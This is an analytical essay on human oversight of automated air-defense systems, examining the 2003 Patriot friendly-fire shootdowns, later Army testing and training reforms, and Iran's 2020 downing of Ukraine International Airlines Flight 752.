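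The accounts disagree about what the track was. According to CNA, Patriot misclassified the lead jet as a ballistic missile and predicted it would land in the area the battalion was defending. Central Command's summary, as the Post reported it, also describes the crews mistaking the jet for a missile. Hawley instead describes a false track, with no object where the display showed a missile. Investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The interceptor, a newer type called PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target's predicted position. According to Hawley, White's jet was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time," and the interceptor found it while searching for the ballistic missile.

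The two versions call for different checks. If the software mislabeled the jet, comparing Patriot's track with the E-3's would have revealed a friendly aircraft in the same place. If interference created the track, the crews needed to know that no other type of sensor had detected a missile, because they would still have faced an apparent attack even if they knew exactly where the friendly jets were. Other sensors could sometimes settle such questions. The Defense Science Board relied on them to confirm that eight real ballistic missiles had been intercepted. The published accounts don't show whether the crews could have checked other sensors quickly enough.

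CNA, Hawley and the Post do not report whether Patriot made its own IFF query or what the query returned. The track met the rule for a ballistic missile falling on a defended area. The three sources also do not give the total time available. The Post reports that the two batteries' detections were seconds apart, and CNA reports that the shot came a few seconds after the order that freed the launchers.

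### The order to make the launchers ready

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley thought commanders wanted a second look before each engagement. This added a human step to an automatic system, but the step only changed the launchers' status and was not tied to any particular target.

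On 2 April the tactical director, the officer running the battle from the battalion's command center, saw the supposed missile and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot in the rush. Once the launchers were ready, the system could fire on the software's classification without further human action, and the first available launcher fired. CNA similarly reports that the operator ordered the units to switch to "operate" mode and that the system engaged the target automatically a few seconds later.

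The Washington Post, however, reported that the command center "ordered that two missiles be launched." The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* likewise lists White's death under "approval to fire" and describes an operator firing two missiles. If these accounts are right, the shootdown was an ordinary mistake that a human approved.

Hawley and CNA are more convincing on this point. They separately explain which settings were in force and why the order had the effect it did, while the Post was paraphrasing a brief official summary that, as the newspaper noted, did not explain how the crews had been fooled. A summary could easily describe an order that in practice caused a launch as an order to launch. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* adds that commanders later barred Patriot crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes, a ban that would make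 little sense if the crews had been approving each shot. However, CNA's report is not entirely consistent, because a later passage says Patriot found the target eligible for engagement "pending operator approval," which would be semi-automatic operation.

If Hawley is right, no one approved the shot at White's jet in the ordinary sense. The director approved what he thought was a step before the firing decision, and the system then fired without further approval. On this account, the F/A-18 shootdown is evidence that a human safeguard fails when its operator does not know what the rest of the system will do next. It is poor evidence that people approve wrong targets when asked. Commanders had only recently introduced the safeguard, in response to the previous shootdown.

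Both batteries and the command center believed they were seeing a hostile missile, and they were becoming more certain. If the system had required the director's permission to fire, he might well have given it. Nobody can know, because the launch came before he had to decide, and a few more seconds could have brought a correction from the E-3 or the radar.

People had another chance to stop the engagement while the missile was in flight. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a formal reprimand for the director. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and that the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an edited online copy of a news story about the same summary, says that soldiers violated standard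 launch procedures but gives no details. A violation would fit the Army board's view better than Hawley's, though the copy is a weak source.

### The F-16 that attacked a Patriot battery

On 24 March, between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery and damaged its radar. The Defense Science Board says he believed the battery was an enemy air-defense system. According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), he was looking for Iraqi air defenses when he noticed that a ground radar was tracking him. Trench Art quotes an unapologetic F-16 pilot who said that nobody on the ground was hurt and that Patriot units had been "locking us up on a regular basis."

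StrategyPage also says that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left its radar and launcher on automatic. The battery did not shoot at the F-16 that attacked it. Even if the battery was unattended, this doesn't show that the automatic system judged better than the pilot, because the F-16 may never have met the system's criteria for classifying it as a missile. StrategyPage is a commentary site that published its account three months after the event, and the official summary does not confirm the detail about the crew.

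The pilot faced much the same problem as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Each saw a signal that could mean an imminent attack, neither could see the other side, and waiting might have been fatal. The pilot also had good reason to fear Patriot after the shootdown the day before. An early Associated Press (2003) report quoted a military spokesman who called the two incidents "separate and distinct" and did not know whether an IFF failure had played a part in the second.

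### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board's task force, which met from August 2003 to June 2004, judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight intercepts were confirmed and one was probable, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The task force warned that the data on the friendly-fire shootdowns were often too limited to establish exact causes, but it identified three general weaknesses.

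One was IFF, whose encrypted Mode 4 had "performed very poorly," as it had in many training exercises before the war. The task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The Tornado case only partly illustrates this problem, because the British board suspected a power failure in that one aircraft, which would not be a flaw in Mode 4 itself. In the F/A-18 case, a reliable IFF reply might have corrected a mislabeled track, but it could not have removed a false track created by interference.

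Another problem was isolation. Planners had assumed that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and early-warning aircraft routinely shared and matched their tracks, but the communication links and the means of matching tracks did not exist on the scale needed. The task force wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone." The battery that shot down the Tornado was isolated because its communications equipment was still in transit. The batteries that tracked White's jet were in touch with their command center, but this contact reinforced their shared mistake. More communication would have helped them only if it had given them the E-3's identification as well as other Patriot crews' opinions.

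The task force also found that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software did not suit the war in Iraq. The system had a largely automatic protocol, and crews were trained to trust it, as a defense against heavy missile attacks would require. But over 30 days in Iraq, Patriot faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The task force called for more operator oversight and control, which later changes to Patriot's software and training were meant to provide.

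Hawley (2007) wrote in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot's software misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and crews' training did not include warnings about it. Crews who did not know that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile had little reason to suspect it during an attack. The Army board criticized the training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment, and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard."

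Hawley attributes the crews' behavior to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The term fits the F/A-18 case better than the Tornado case. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director had information available about the friendly jets and, according to CNA, did not examine it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had made the only identification check its equipment offered and then followed its rules. Telling that crew to be more skeptical would have helped little unless it also had another source of information or a reason to wait.

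More operator control therefore addresses the second shootdown better than the first. If the batteries near Karbala had needed explicit approval for each target, the director's order to get ready would not have caused a launch. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably did give explicit approval. For that case, the task force's recommendation of safe return corridors may matter more, since both aircraft were on their way home when they were hit. UPI described "airborne highways" that kept aircraft over Iraq apart, but CNA lists the decision not to set up return-to-base corridors among the missed chances to prevent White's death. A corridor is a form of procedural identification that works even when a transponder is silent, but a crew has to know where the corridor is and the software has to locate the aircraft correctly.

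### Why the published failure rates differ

Hawley counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles and two were shootdowns of friendly aircraft. The rate of friendly shootdowns, 18 percent, worried the Army. The press figure of three in twelve, or 25 percent, adds the F-16 incident to both numbers. That incident should not count as a wrongful Patriot engagement, because the Patriot battery was the victim. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* included it when it called White's death the "third known time" that a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy. The Defense Science Board also speaks of three fratricide incidents.

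Dividing the 11 engagements by what the crews thought they were shooting at gives a more informative result:

| What is counted | Friendly-fire cases | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US Patriot engagements | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| The same, with the F-16 incident added | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| Shots at supposed ballistic missiles | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Shots at supposed anti-radiation missiles | 1 | 1 | 100% |

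The only time a US crew fired at what it took for an anti-radiation missile, it killed two allies. One case is too few to establish an error rate, but it supports the British complaint that the criteria were too broad for Iraq. Crews firing at supposed ballistic missiles were right in nine of ten engagements. Hawley's 2017 account obscures this difference by calling all 11 "ballistic missile engagements," although he also says the crew that shot down the Tornado was firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile. The number of engagements also depends on how one groups the shots. One briefing to the task force covered Patriot "volleys" numbered 2 to 15, so a rate based on volleys would be different.

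The Defense Science Board considered how many chances Patriot had to make a mistake. Up to 40 US fire units and 22 from four coalition nations were in the region, which the board rounded to 60. If each unit had observed each of the 41,000 flights once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations of friendly aircraft, and two wrongful shootdowns would be fewer than one per million. The true number of observations is unknown, since no battery could see all of Iraq but many would have seen the same aircraft repeatedly. The board put the total in the millions and concluded that even very unlikely failures could kill someone.

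Both figures can be correct, because 18 percent is the share of Patriot shots that hit friendly aircraft, while less than one in a million is the share of friendly aircraft in view of a battery that came under fire. The board's ratio of 4,000 friendly to one enemy divides the coalition's flights by the nine ballistic missiles engaged (the exact result is about 4,600). It shows how rarely crews met a real target, but it does not count hostile aircraft, which Patriot was not assigned to fight.

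These rates count only the occasions when a person or a launcher fired, so they don't measure how well the crews filtered out false targets. Measuring that would require the number of false missile tracks that crews saw and let pass, which neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's gives. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, a Dallas television investigation, asked whether "chronic problems" with the newly upgraded system had contributed to White's death, while the Army was publicly praising its record against the nine missiles. The F-16 pilot's complaint about regular lock-ons suggests that batteries often tracked friendly aircraft without shooting at them. But a radar can track an aircraft that its software has labeled correctly, so his complaint does not show how many of those tracks appeared as missiles, or whether a person decided to hold fire.

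## Efforts after 2003 to give Patriot crews real control

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commanding general at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how a Patriot crew could be alert at the right time. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The question reached Hawley, who later led the Army's internal effort to improve Patriot operators' vigilance.

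Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, long before the two shootdowns of 2003. He wrote a paper that applied existing research on people and automation to air defense, and he urged Patriot's developers and trainers to be cautious, but he "got nowhere." A senior warrant officer who had helped investigate the shootdowns later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. But Hawley thinks specialists in his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make with a system, and are very weak at predicting when the errors will happen or how many there will be.

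### How automation leaves an operator unready

In automatic mode, the operator watches a computer handle each engagement instead of handling it himself. He has less to do from moment to moment but more status information to watch, because automated systems tend to have more components. Few people can stay alert for hours while nothing unusual happens, because doing so is hard mental work. After a long run of correct results, the operator also comes to believe that the system is always right, so he skips checks he should make.

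Meanwhile he gets less practice at doing the work himself. He also loses situational awareness, his knowledge of what is in the sky and what the system is doing about it. When the system makes a mistake, he notices late and needs time to catch up, but in air defense he may have only seconds. Hawley thought this rush to catch up was what Vane meant by the minute of panic.

Intervening also takes more skill than the routine work the computer now does. To overrule a label, an operator must know how the software chose it and when the software tends to be wrong. Hawley therefore rejects the common belief that crews need less training as automation increases. Simulators help only partly, because the extreme situations in which a crew must intervene are the hardest to train for.

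This account fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado's, because the crew that fired at the Tornado had almost nothing to check its display against. Hawley also reports that the Army reduced its crews' experience level and training after the 1991 Gulf War, so some of the errors of 2003 could have come from thin training rather than a decline in skill on the job.

Patriot's automatic mode was still mostly all or nothing. It gave even a skilled operator few "decision leverage points," Hawley's term for points where an operator can influence an engagement in progress. An engineer at Patriot's prime contractor told Hawley that the firing logic came from Safeguard, an American system that the Army briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once Safeguard's crew had permission to start, the computer controlled most of the battle. That was reasonable for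 a nuclear war, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes in identification are more likely.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. It came to rely on that mode after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, a change Hawley blames on complacency.

### When approval changes nothing

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system." American policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but he says nobody has clearly defined the term. In practice, he writes, officials have accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting the requirement.

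Human approval improves the choice of targets only if the operator refuses a larger share of false targets than of real ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that Patriot's software labels 100 tracks as hostile, of which 90 are attackers and 10 are friendly aircraft. An operator who approves every track fires at all 10 friendly aircraft, just as automatic mode would. An operator who refuses one track in ten at random fires on average at 9 friendly aircraft and 81 attackers, so the share of wrongful shots is still 10 percent, and 9 attackers get through. An operator who can tell the tracks apart might refuse 8 of the friendly aircraft and only 2 of the attackers, which would cut the share of wrongful shots to about 2 percent.

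The laboratory's study of the shootdowns supports part of this claim. It found that the Army had trusted Patriot naively, had not prepared crews to oversee it, and had not accepted that supervising an automatic system differs from operating one by hand. It also found that unwarranted reliance on the automation was a major cause of the shootdowns. Hawley adds that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in later operational tests, especially when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for. This evidence is more telling because it links the errors to gaps in training. But he gives no counts and does not compare how well-trained and poorly trained crews handled the same false tracks.

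His claim also leaves out the harm an unprepared crew can do. A poorly trained operator may press the wrong button or hesitate over a real missile, which automatic mode does not do. In the F/A-18 case, standby was keeping the launchers from firing until the director, because of a misunderstanding, gave an order that took them off it.

Hawley is not sure training can solve the problem. He writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise one reliably. He places Patriot in what the design researcher Donald Norman called the "dangerous middle ground" of automation, where the machine is too unreliable to leave alone but does so much that its operators are unready to step in. He does not want to abandon automation, because a large missile attack could overwhelm a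 crew that tried to control every shot.

### What Hawley asked for and what the Army changed

Hawley sets out three requirements for using such systems prudently. Crews must accept that the system makes mistakes, and learn through experience when to trust it. They need expertise built over time on "tough cases" rather than drills. Developers must be able to revise a design as they learn how people use it. His models are organizations such as air traffic control centers and nuclear submarines, which perform reliably in unpredictable conditions partly because their people stay wary. In 2017 he judged that Patriot units still did not belong in that group.

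According to Hawley, the Army's most important change after 2003 was accepting that Patriot is not always right. The Army also added oversight to the steps that lead to an engagement, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators to query the system about how it had classified and identified a track. A query can reveal that a label doesn't fit the recorded speed or altitude. It helps much less if the track itself is false, because the answer relies on data from the same radar that produced the error.

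The Army did not substantially lengthen training, and most of the new material was added to old courses. Its personnel system also kept moving soldiers out of air-battle jobs before they became proficient. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots when Hawley wrote in 2017. That involved someone outside the battery in the decision but did not make the battery's crew better at judging a track.

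Meanwhile, the Army, Navy and Air Force each started a program to buy Mode 5, the newer encrypted IFF mode, according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a mid-2000s report by the Pentagon's test office. They aimed to combine IFF replies with other methods of identification so that crews could also recognize enemies and neutrals. Mode 5 can reduce the failures that plagued Mode 4, but it cannot identify an aircraft whose transponder has lost power.

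The Army upgrades Patriot's software in numbered versions called post-deployment builds, or PDBs. PDB-8, which it tested in 2016 and 2017, was meant to improve identification and Mode 5, and to reduce false tracks. Shephard Media's *US successfully tests Patriot system* says PDB-8 included a new operator station with color touch screens and was supposed to make Patriot easier to use. Army Technology quotes a sergeant who tested another upgraded version and found it "a lot easier to pick up" for new soldiers. Soldiers can learn the controls faster with an easier screen, but a soldier who operates it fluently may still not know when the software is likely to be wrong.

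### What the tests found

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports to Congress each year on weapons tests. The office's *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* summarizes a test of the PDB-6 software that ran from 2006 to 2007. The software increased some operators' workload, and some tasks required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The upgrade therefore widened the training gap for some of the people it was supposed to help. Patriot did exchange information with other air-defense systems much better than it had in 2002.

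Identification problems persisted too. According to DOT&E's 2009 entry on the program, Patriot misclassified some targets in tests of PDB-6.5 in late 2008 and engaged some that it should not have. It also failed to engage some that it should have, so making the system more cautious would not have solved the problem. The entry does not give the number of errors or indicate whether an operator had approved the wrong shots. The Army could not test Mode 5 then because the Federal Aviation Administration feared that some of the interrogator's signals would endanger air traffic. Engineers later disabled the function that worried the agency.

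In 2013 DOT&E judged that Patriot training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements." It based this judgment on a test of PDB-7 that ran from May 2012 to January 2013, and said the same had been true in the tests of PDB-6 and PDB-6.5. Shortly before the PDB-7 test, the Army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy, so the results may understate how well a typical unit would perform. But the transfers were also an example of the personnel practices that Hawley had criticized.

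Patriot crews could follow their training exactly and still fail, because some of the procedures they learned were untested or poor. In 2009 the Army reviewed 102 critical Patriot tasks in an exercise at Fort Bliss. It had to rewrite 46 of them and could not test 18. The Army did not thoroughly examine its working procedures before the PDB-7 test, and DOT&E found that the procedures crews used against some threats had made Patriot perform worse.

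The office's reports for the next few years repeated the judgment on training, but DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*, the entry for 2015, still cited the PDB-7 test. The repeated warnings show that the problem remained unresolved, but they are not new evidence that crews were failing. New evidence came from the PDB-8 test, which ended in November 2017. Patriot hit all five targets in the live firings, but DOT&E still found the training inadequate for complex engagements. Hitting a target launched for a test is weak evidence that a crew would recognize a friendly aircraft.

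A year later, DOT&E rated PDB-8 as comparable to or better than PDB-7. It also reported that the long-standing training shortfalls continued and that the upgrade had brought "new problems in human-systems integration," meaning the fit between the equipment and the people using it. The office put the details in a classified report, so the public summary does not show whether the problems affected identification or something less dangerous, such as menu layout.

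None of these summaries gives the rate at which crews approved false targets, which would show whether human control had improved. Gaps in the test program made that rate harder to learn. Since 2005, DOT&E had recommended that the Army test Patriot during large exercises with many kinds of aircraft, the conditions closest to the crowded sky over Iraq. That recommendation was still open in 2017.

The other gap concerned anti-radiation missiles, which the software had mistaken the Tornado for. In one tracking test, an operator classified such a missile by hand and the crew made procedural errors, according to DOT&E's 2008 entry on the program. The Army planned to check the corrections by firing at two more targets in December 2007, but both targets failed soon after launch. In 2017 DOT&E was still asking for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile. A successful test would show only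 that Patriot can recognize a real missile. To find out whether the Tornado error could happen again, testers would also have to fly friendly aircraft with silent transponders toward a battery on descents like the Tornado's.

Public information becomes scarcer after 2018. DOT&E completed a report on a test of the next version, PDB-8.1, in December 2023, but its list of that year's reports gives only the title. The office's 2023 annual report describes testers feeding simulated combat scenes into live Patriot batteries. Testers could use that method to show crews hundreds of false or ambiguous tracks without endangering anyone, and measure how often the crews refuse to fire.

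The Army is also connecting Patriot's radars and launchers to other radars through a new command network, the Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS). The network addresses the isolation of the batteries in 2003, and a second type of radar could give crews an independent check on a false track. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* says that the office assessed whether soldiers could operate the network and were adequately trained, but it put the results in a classified report in March 2023. DOT&E wrote the following year that the Army still had to demonstrate its corrections, with a further test planned for 2025. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the network among its Army programs but has no separate entry for Patriot. It says surveys are often the only way to assess operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys can reveal an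 overworked crew, but they may miss a crew that trusts a wrong label, because that crew may feel comfortable.

### Did the Navy keep better control than the Army?

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared the Army and Navy in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In their account, the Army relied heavily on Patriot's automation, while the Navy kept people more closely involved in running Aegis. If they are right, similar technology can be more or less safe depending on how an organization trains its people and what it expects of them.

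The Army half of the comparison is well supported. The Defense Science Board, the British inquiry and Hawley all found that the Army had taught crews to trust Patriot, and training problems persisted in later tests. The Navy half is harder to establish from the accidents. The Navy may have avoided automation bias on the Vincennes, but the crew made an equally deadly mistake by replacing a correct altitude with a wrong one.

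The Gettysburg shootdown in 2024 also counts against a simple contrast between the Army and the Navy, since the Navy itself cited a lack of integrated training before the incident. The two services work under different conditions, so some of the difference that CSET attributes to the organizations could come from crew size, communications or the type of target.

A fair comparison would give Army and Navy crews similar false tracks and similar time to decide, then count how many tracks each service's crews declined to engage. The accidents show that the two services failed in different ways, but not that the Navy's use of human operators was safer overall.

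### Whether the software set crews up to fail

In *Machine Failing* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that flawed military software procurement and development set crews up to fail both on the Vincennes in 1988 and in the Patriot batteries in 2003. In his view, the crews' mistakes began years earlier, when developers decided how the systems would work without learning enough from the people who would use them.

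Hawley describes the same process from the inside. The Pentagon fixes detailed requirements at the start, then builds, tests and fields the system. Most serious evaluation happens just before a formal decision point, when there is rarely time or money to redesign anything. He calls this an "irreversible waterfall" because information passes only from earlier stages to later ones, and he saw it continuing in the programs meant to succeed Patriot.

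The Patriot case supports Ding's argument well. Prewar tests had shown the developers that the system misclassified tracks, but this feedback came too late or carried too little weight to change the design. More contact with users would therefore not be enough unless somebody also had the power and money to delay a nearly finished system.

Ding's argument explains the Vincennes's displays better than it explains the rest of the accident. Designers who had watched officers fight a confusing battle might have put the altitude on the large screens, but procurement does not explain why the ship had an unqualified air-warfare coordinator. Better software might have made the error easier to catch without removing its other causes.

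If Ding is right, the Army and Navy shared a weakness that CSET's contrast between them cannot explain. His argument also implies a limit to what more training can achieve, because an operator who knows that the software is unreliable still needs information from his console or over the radio to identify which label is wrong.

### Patriot in Ukraine

Ukrainian crews have used Patriot in combat since 2023, after learning the system far more quickly than American crews normally do. *Falling short* (Gourley, 2024) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found shortfalls in the training for the Patriots sent to Ukraine. This is a reason to expect mistakes, but not evidence that a crew shot at the wrong aircraft.

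The most prominent allegation concerns a Ukrainian F-16 that crashed on 26 August 2024 during a large Russian missile and drone attack, killing its pilot, Oleksiy Mes. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of Ukraine's parliament, said that a Patriot had shot it down because units had failed to coordinate. Such a failure would resemble the isolation of the battery that hit the Tornado. But her claim is not the finding of an investigation, and it doesn't include what label the track carried, whether the jet answered an IFF query or whether an operator approved the shot. Without those details, the claim is not enough to determine whether a person had a real chance to prevent the loss.

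## The downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 8 January 2020

On the morning of 8 January 2020, the operator of an Iranian Tor-M1 fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had left Tehran for Kyiv a few minutes earlier. All 176 people aboard died. According to Iran, the operator needed a coordination center's approval to fire, tried to reach the center, heard nothing back and fired anyway. Unlike the Patriot shootdowns, which raised doubts about the value of approval, this one happened without approval from anyone above the operator.

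The Tor-M1 belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from Iran's regular army. Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board issued a factual report in July 2020 and a final report in March 2021. Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, had a forensic team of public servants check Iran's account against open sources and classified intelligence. The team published its findings in *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021).

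### The alert and the open airspace

On 3 January a US drone strike near Baghdad had killed Major General Qassem Soleimani, commander of the IRGC's Quds Force. At about 2:00 a.m. Tehran time on 8 January, Iran retaliated by firing some 22 ballistic missiles at two Iraqi air bases that housed American troops. Expecting an American counterstrike that never came, it put its air defenses on their highest alert and moved mobile missile units to temporary positions around the capital. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, head of the IRGC's aerospace force, later said that the Tor-M1 had arrived at Bidkaneh, west of Tehran, around midnight and that the air-defense network had warned its units several times about incoming cruise missiles.

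Iran's military says it assessed beforehand how likely its forces were to mistake an airliner for an attacker. It rated the risk as very high for flights crossing the Iraqi border, high on four air routes in western Iran, and low for departures from Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport. Tehran's airspace therefore stayed open, but from about 4:00 a.m. the military had to approve each departure before the aircraft started its engines, so that air-defense units would know which aircraft were civilian.

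Flight 752 went through this procedure. Its pilots asked to start their engines at 5:51, the request reached a joint civil-military center at 5:54, and the clearance came a minute later. The airliner took off at 6:12, so the military had known about the flight for about 17 minutes. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) likewise reports that the air-defense coordination center had cleared the departure. Iran has not explained whether anyone passed this information to the missile crew. If nobody did, the procedure could not have helped the person deciding whether to fire.

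### The last minutes

The times below come mainly from Iran's final report, as the Government of Canada relayed them.

| Tehran time | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 6:12 | Flight 752 takes off | |
| 6:13:56 | The operator detects a target and begins to assess it as a threat | about 2 minutes |
| 6:14:19 | He tries to report it to the coordination center | 23 seconds |
| 6:14:39 | He fires the first missile | 20 seconds |
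| 6:14:56 | The missile explodes near the aircraft, and the flight data recorder stops | 17 seconds |
| 6:15:09 | He fires the second missile | 13 seconds |
| 6:15:15 | The cockpit voice recorder stops | 6 seconds |
| 6:18:23 | The aircraft hits the ground | 3 minutes 8 seconds |

The operator had 43 seconds between detecting the aircraft and firing at it, and he spent the last 20 without an answer from the center. Hajizadeh told reporters that the operator had "10 seconds to decide," which is less time than Iran's own timeline allowed, though Hajizadeh may have been counting from a later moment. The earlier factual report, quoted in OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors*, put the first launch two seconds later, at 6:14:41.

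The operator fired the second missile 30 seconds after the first. According to Rappler, Iranian investigators wrote that he did so after seeing the target continue on its path. Air-defense crews often launch two missiles together and then check the result. This operator checked after the first missile, so he made two separate decisions to fire without approval. The Canadian timeline lists no second call to the center between the two launches.

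The operator also had a chance to abort after each launch. The Tor-M1 steers its missile by radio from the vehicle, and experts told the Canadian team that he could probably have prevented a hit by cutting off guidance at any point before the intercept. The first missile took 17 seconds to reach the airliner. As with Patriot, the chance to abort was of little use because the operator had learned nothing new since firing.

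### How a departing airliner seemed to come from Iraq

A Tor-M1 uses north as a reference to display the direction of its targets. If that reference is wrong, the display shows every object at the correct distance but in the wrong direction. According to Iran, the crew moved the vehicle that night and did not realign it properly. Iran's *Factual Report* of July 2020 gave the resulting error as 107 degrees, and the final report gave it as 105.

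According to the *Factual Report*, the operator saw a target to the west-southwest, at a bearing of 250 degrees, flying roughly northeast on a course of 52 degrees. The error had added 107 degrees to both figures. Subtracting that gives a bearing of 143 degrees, to the southeast, where the airport was, and a course of 305 degrees, or northwest, the direction Flight 752 was flying.

Published figures for the false course differ slightly. World of Aviation reports that the airliner's true heading was 309 degrees and that the operator saw 56, which also fits an error of 107 degrees (309 + 107 − 360 = 56). With the final report's error of 105 degrees, the same heading would appear as 54. On any of the published figures, the aircraft would have appeared to be flying toward the Tehran area from the direction of Iraq, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the explanation.

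The misalignment changed the direction from which Flight 752 appeared to come, but not its distance, its speed or whether it was getting closer. The operator correctly saw that it was approaching his missile vehicle, on a course about 18 degrees off a direct line, and the display showed the same angle. The false direction made a routine departure look like the attack that his commanders expected.

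The error may also have drawn the operator's attention to the airport. Air-defense crews often watch an assigned sector, and a crew told to watch the approaches from Iraq would have set its sector toward the west or southwest on the display. Because of the misalignment, the radar would actually have covered the area to the southeast, where airliners were taking off. Experts consulted by the Government of Canada thought the operator could have become fixated on targets in that area, but they did not know whether he had been using an assigned sector.

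### What the operator could still have noticed

Even with the wrong direction, the track differed from a cruise missile's. Flight 752 was climbing, while a cruise missile usually approaches at low altitude, and a Boeing 737 soon after takeoff is slower than most cruise missiles. Iran's investigators concluded that the operator could have identified an airliner despite the misalignment. The Canadian team agreed that the error should not have affected the altitude or speed the operator saw, but it did not know how precisely this vehicle displayed altitude. If the display made a climb hard to see, he had less evidence that the aircraft was an airliner than Iran's investigators implied.

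The airliner's transponder was working, but the vehicle may have been unable to query it. Some Russian IFF equipment uses a different radio band from civil transponders. The Canadian team could not determine whether this vehicle had such equipment, or whether it was switched on.

The Tor-M1 also has a television camera, through which the operator might have seen the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, although lights on the horizon could have obscured them. Some countries with older systems take another precaution and mark civil air routes on the radar display. With this misalignment, those markings could have done harm, because they would have stayed in their mapped positions while the airliner's track appeared more than 100 degrees away. Flight 752 would then have appeared to be outside any civil route.

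The operator normally works with at least two other people, including a vehicle commander. Iran's final report concentrates on the operator and does not explain what the others saw or did. The Government of Canada had unconfirmed information that the operator may have been a trainer on the system. If he was, poor basic training would be a less likely explanation for the misidentification, and the pressure of the alert would be a more likely one.

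Repeated warnings about cruise missiles could also have produced scenario fulfillment, which Fogarty suggested had affected the Vincennes crew. Hajizadeh said the operator had taken the airliner for a cruise missile. But the same mistake could have come from a poor altitude display or an operator who looked only at direction and range. Iran's report does not explain how the operator reached his conclusion, so the evidence does not favor any of these explanations over the others.

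### The approval that never came

IRGC procedure required the operator to contact the coordination center, verify the target and receive an order to fire. The Canadian team thought that Iran had probably moved authority to fire to a lower level than usual that night, but that the operator himself was very unlikely to hold it. According to CTV News' *Iran takes Canada, UK, Sweden, Ukraine to court over 2020 downed jet*, Iran told the International Court of Justice in 2025 that its forces had fired "without obtaining authorisation, contrary to mandatory military regulations."

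The center could have independently checked the operator's report. Iran says that civilian radar data and the flight's details had reached its civil-military coordination system. If the center had this information, it could have seen that there was an airliner to the operator's southeast and nothing to his west. Janes noted that the center might then have realized that the vehicle was misaligned. Even without working out the cause, the center would have had a reason to ask him to wait.

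The launches show that the vehicle could fire without a signal from the center, so the operator could disobey the requirement to get approval. A lock that opened only on a coded signal from headquarters would have stopped him, but it would also have left the crew defenseless whenever its radio failed, and an enemy might jam the radio before attacking. Few commanders would accept such a lock without an exception for self-defense, and an operator who believed that a cruise missile was heading his way might have used that exception.

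A second line to headquarters would be a less drastic protection. Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or an overloaded network had blocked the call. Tehran's military prosecutor, Gholam Abbas Torki, said there was no solid evidence of hacking or disruption, and the Government of Canada found no evidence of jamming. It considered overload more likely, either because the network lacked capacity or because the people receiving the messages could not keep up. An overload should have affected other missile crews too, but Iran has not reported that it did. If overload was the cause, the alert gave every unit more to report and so made the approval procedure less reliable when crews were most likely to need it.

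The Tor-M1's operator decided to fire on the airliner; the system did not attack automatically. If human authorization means approval by any one person, his decision was enough. Iran's rule also required a superior's approval, which he never received. The case shows that an operator can bypass an approval rule under pressure, but not how well a superior would have judged the target.

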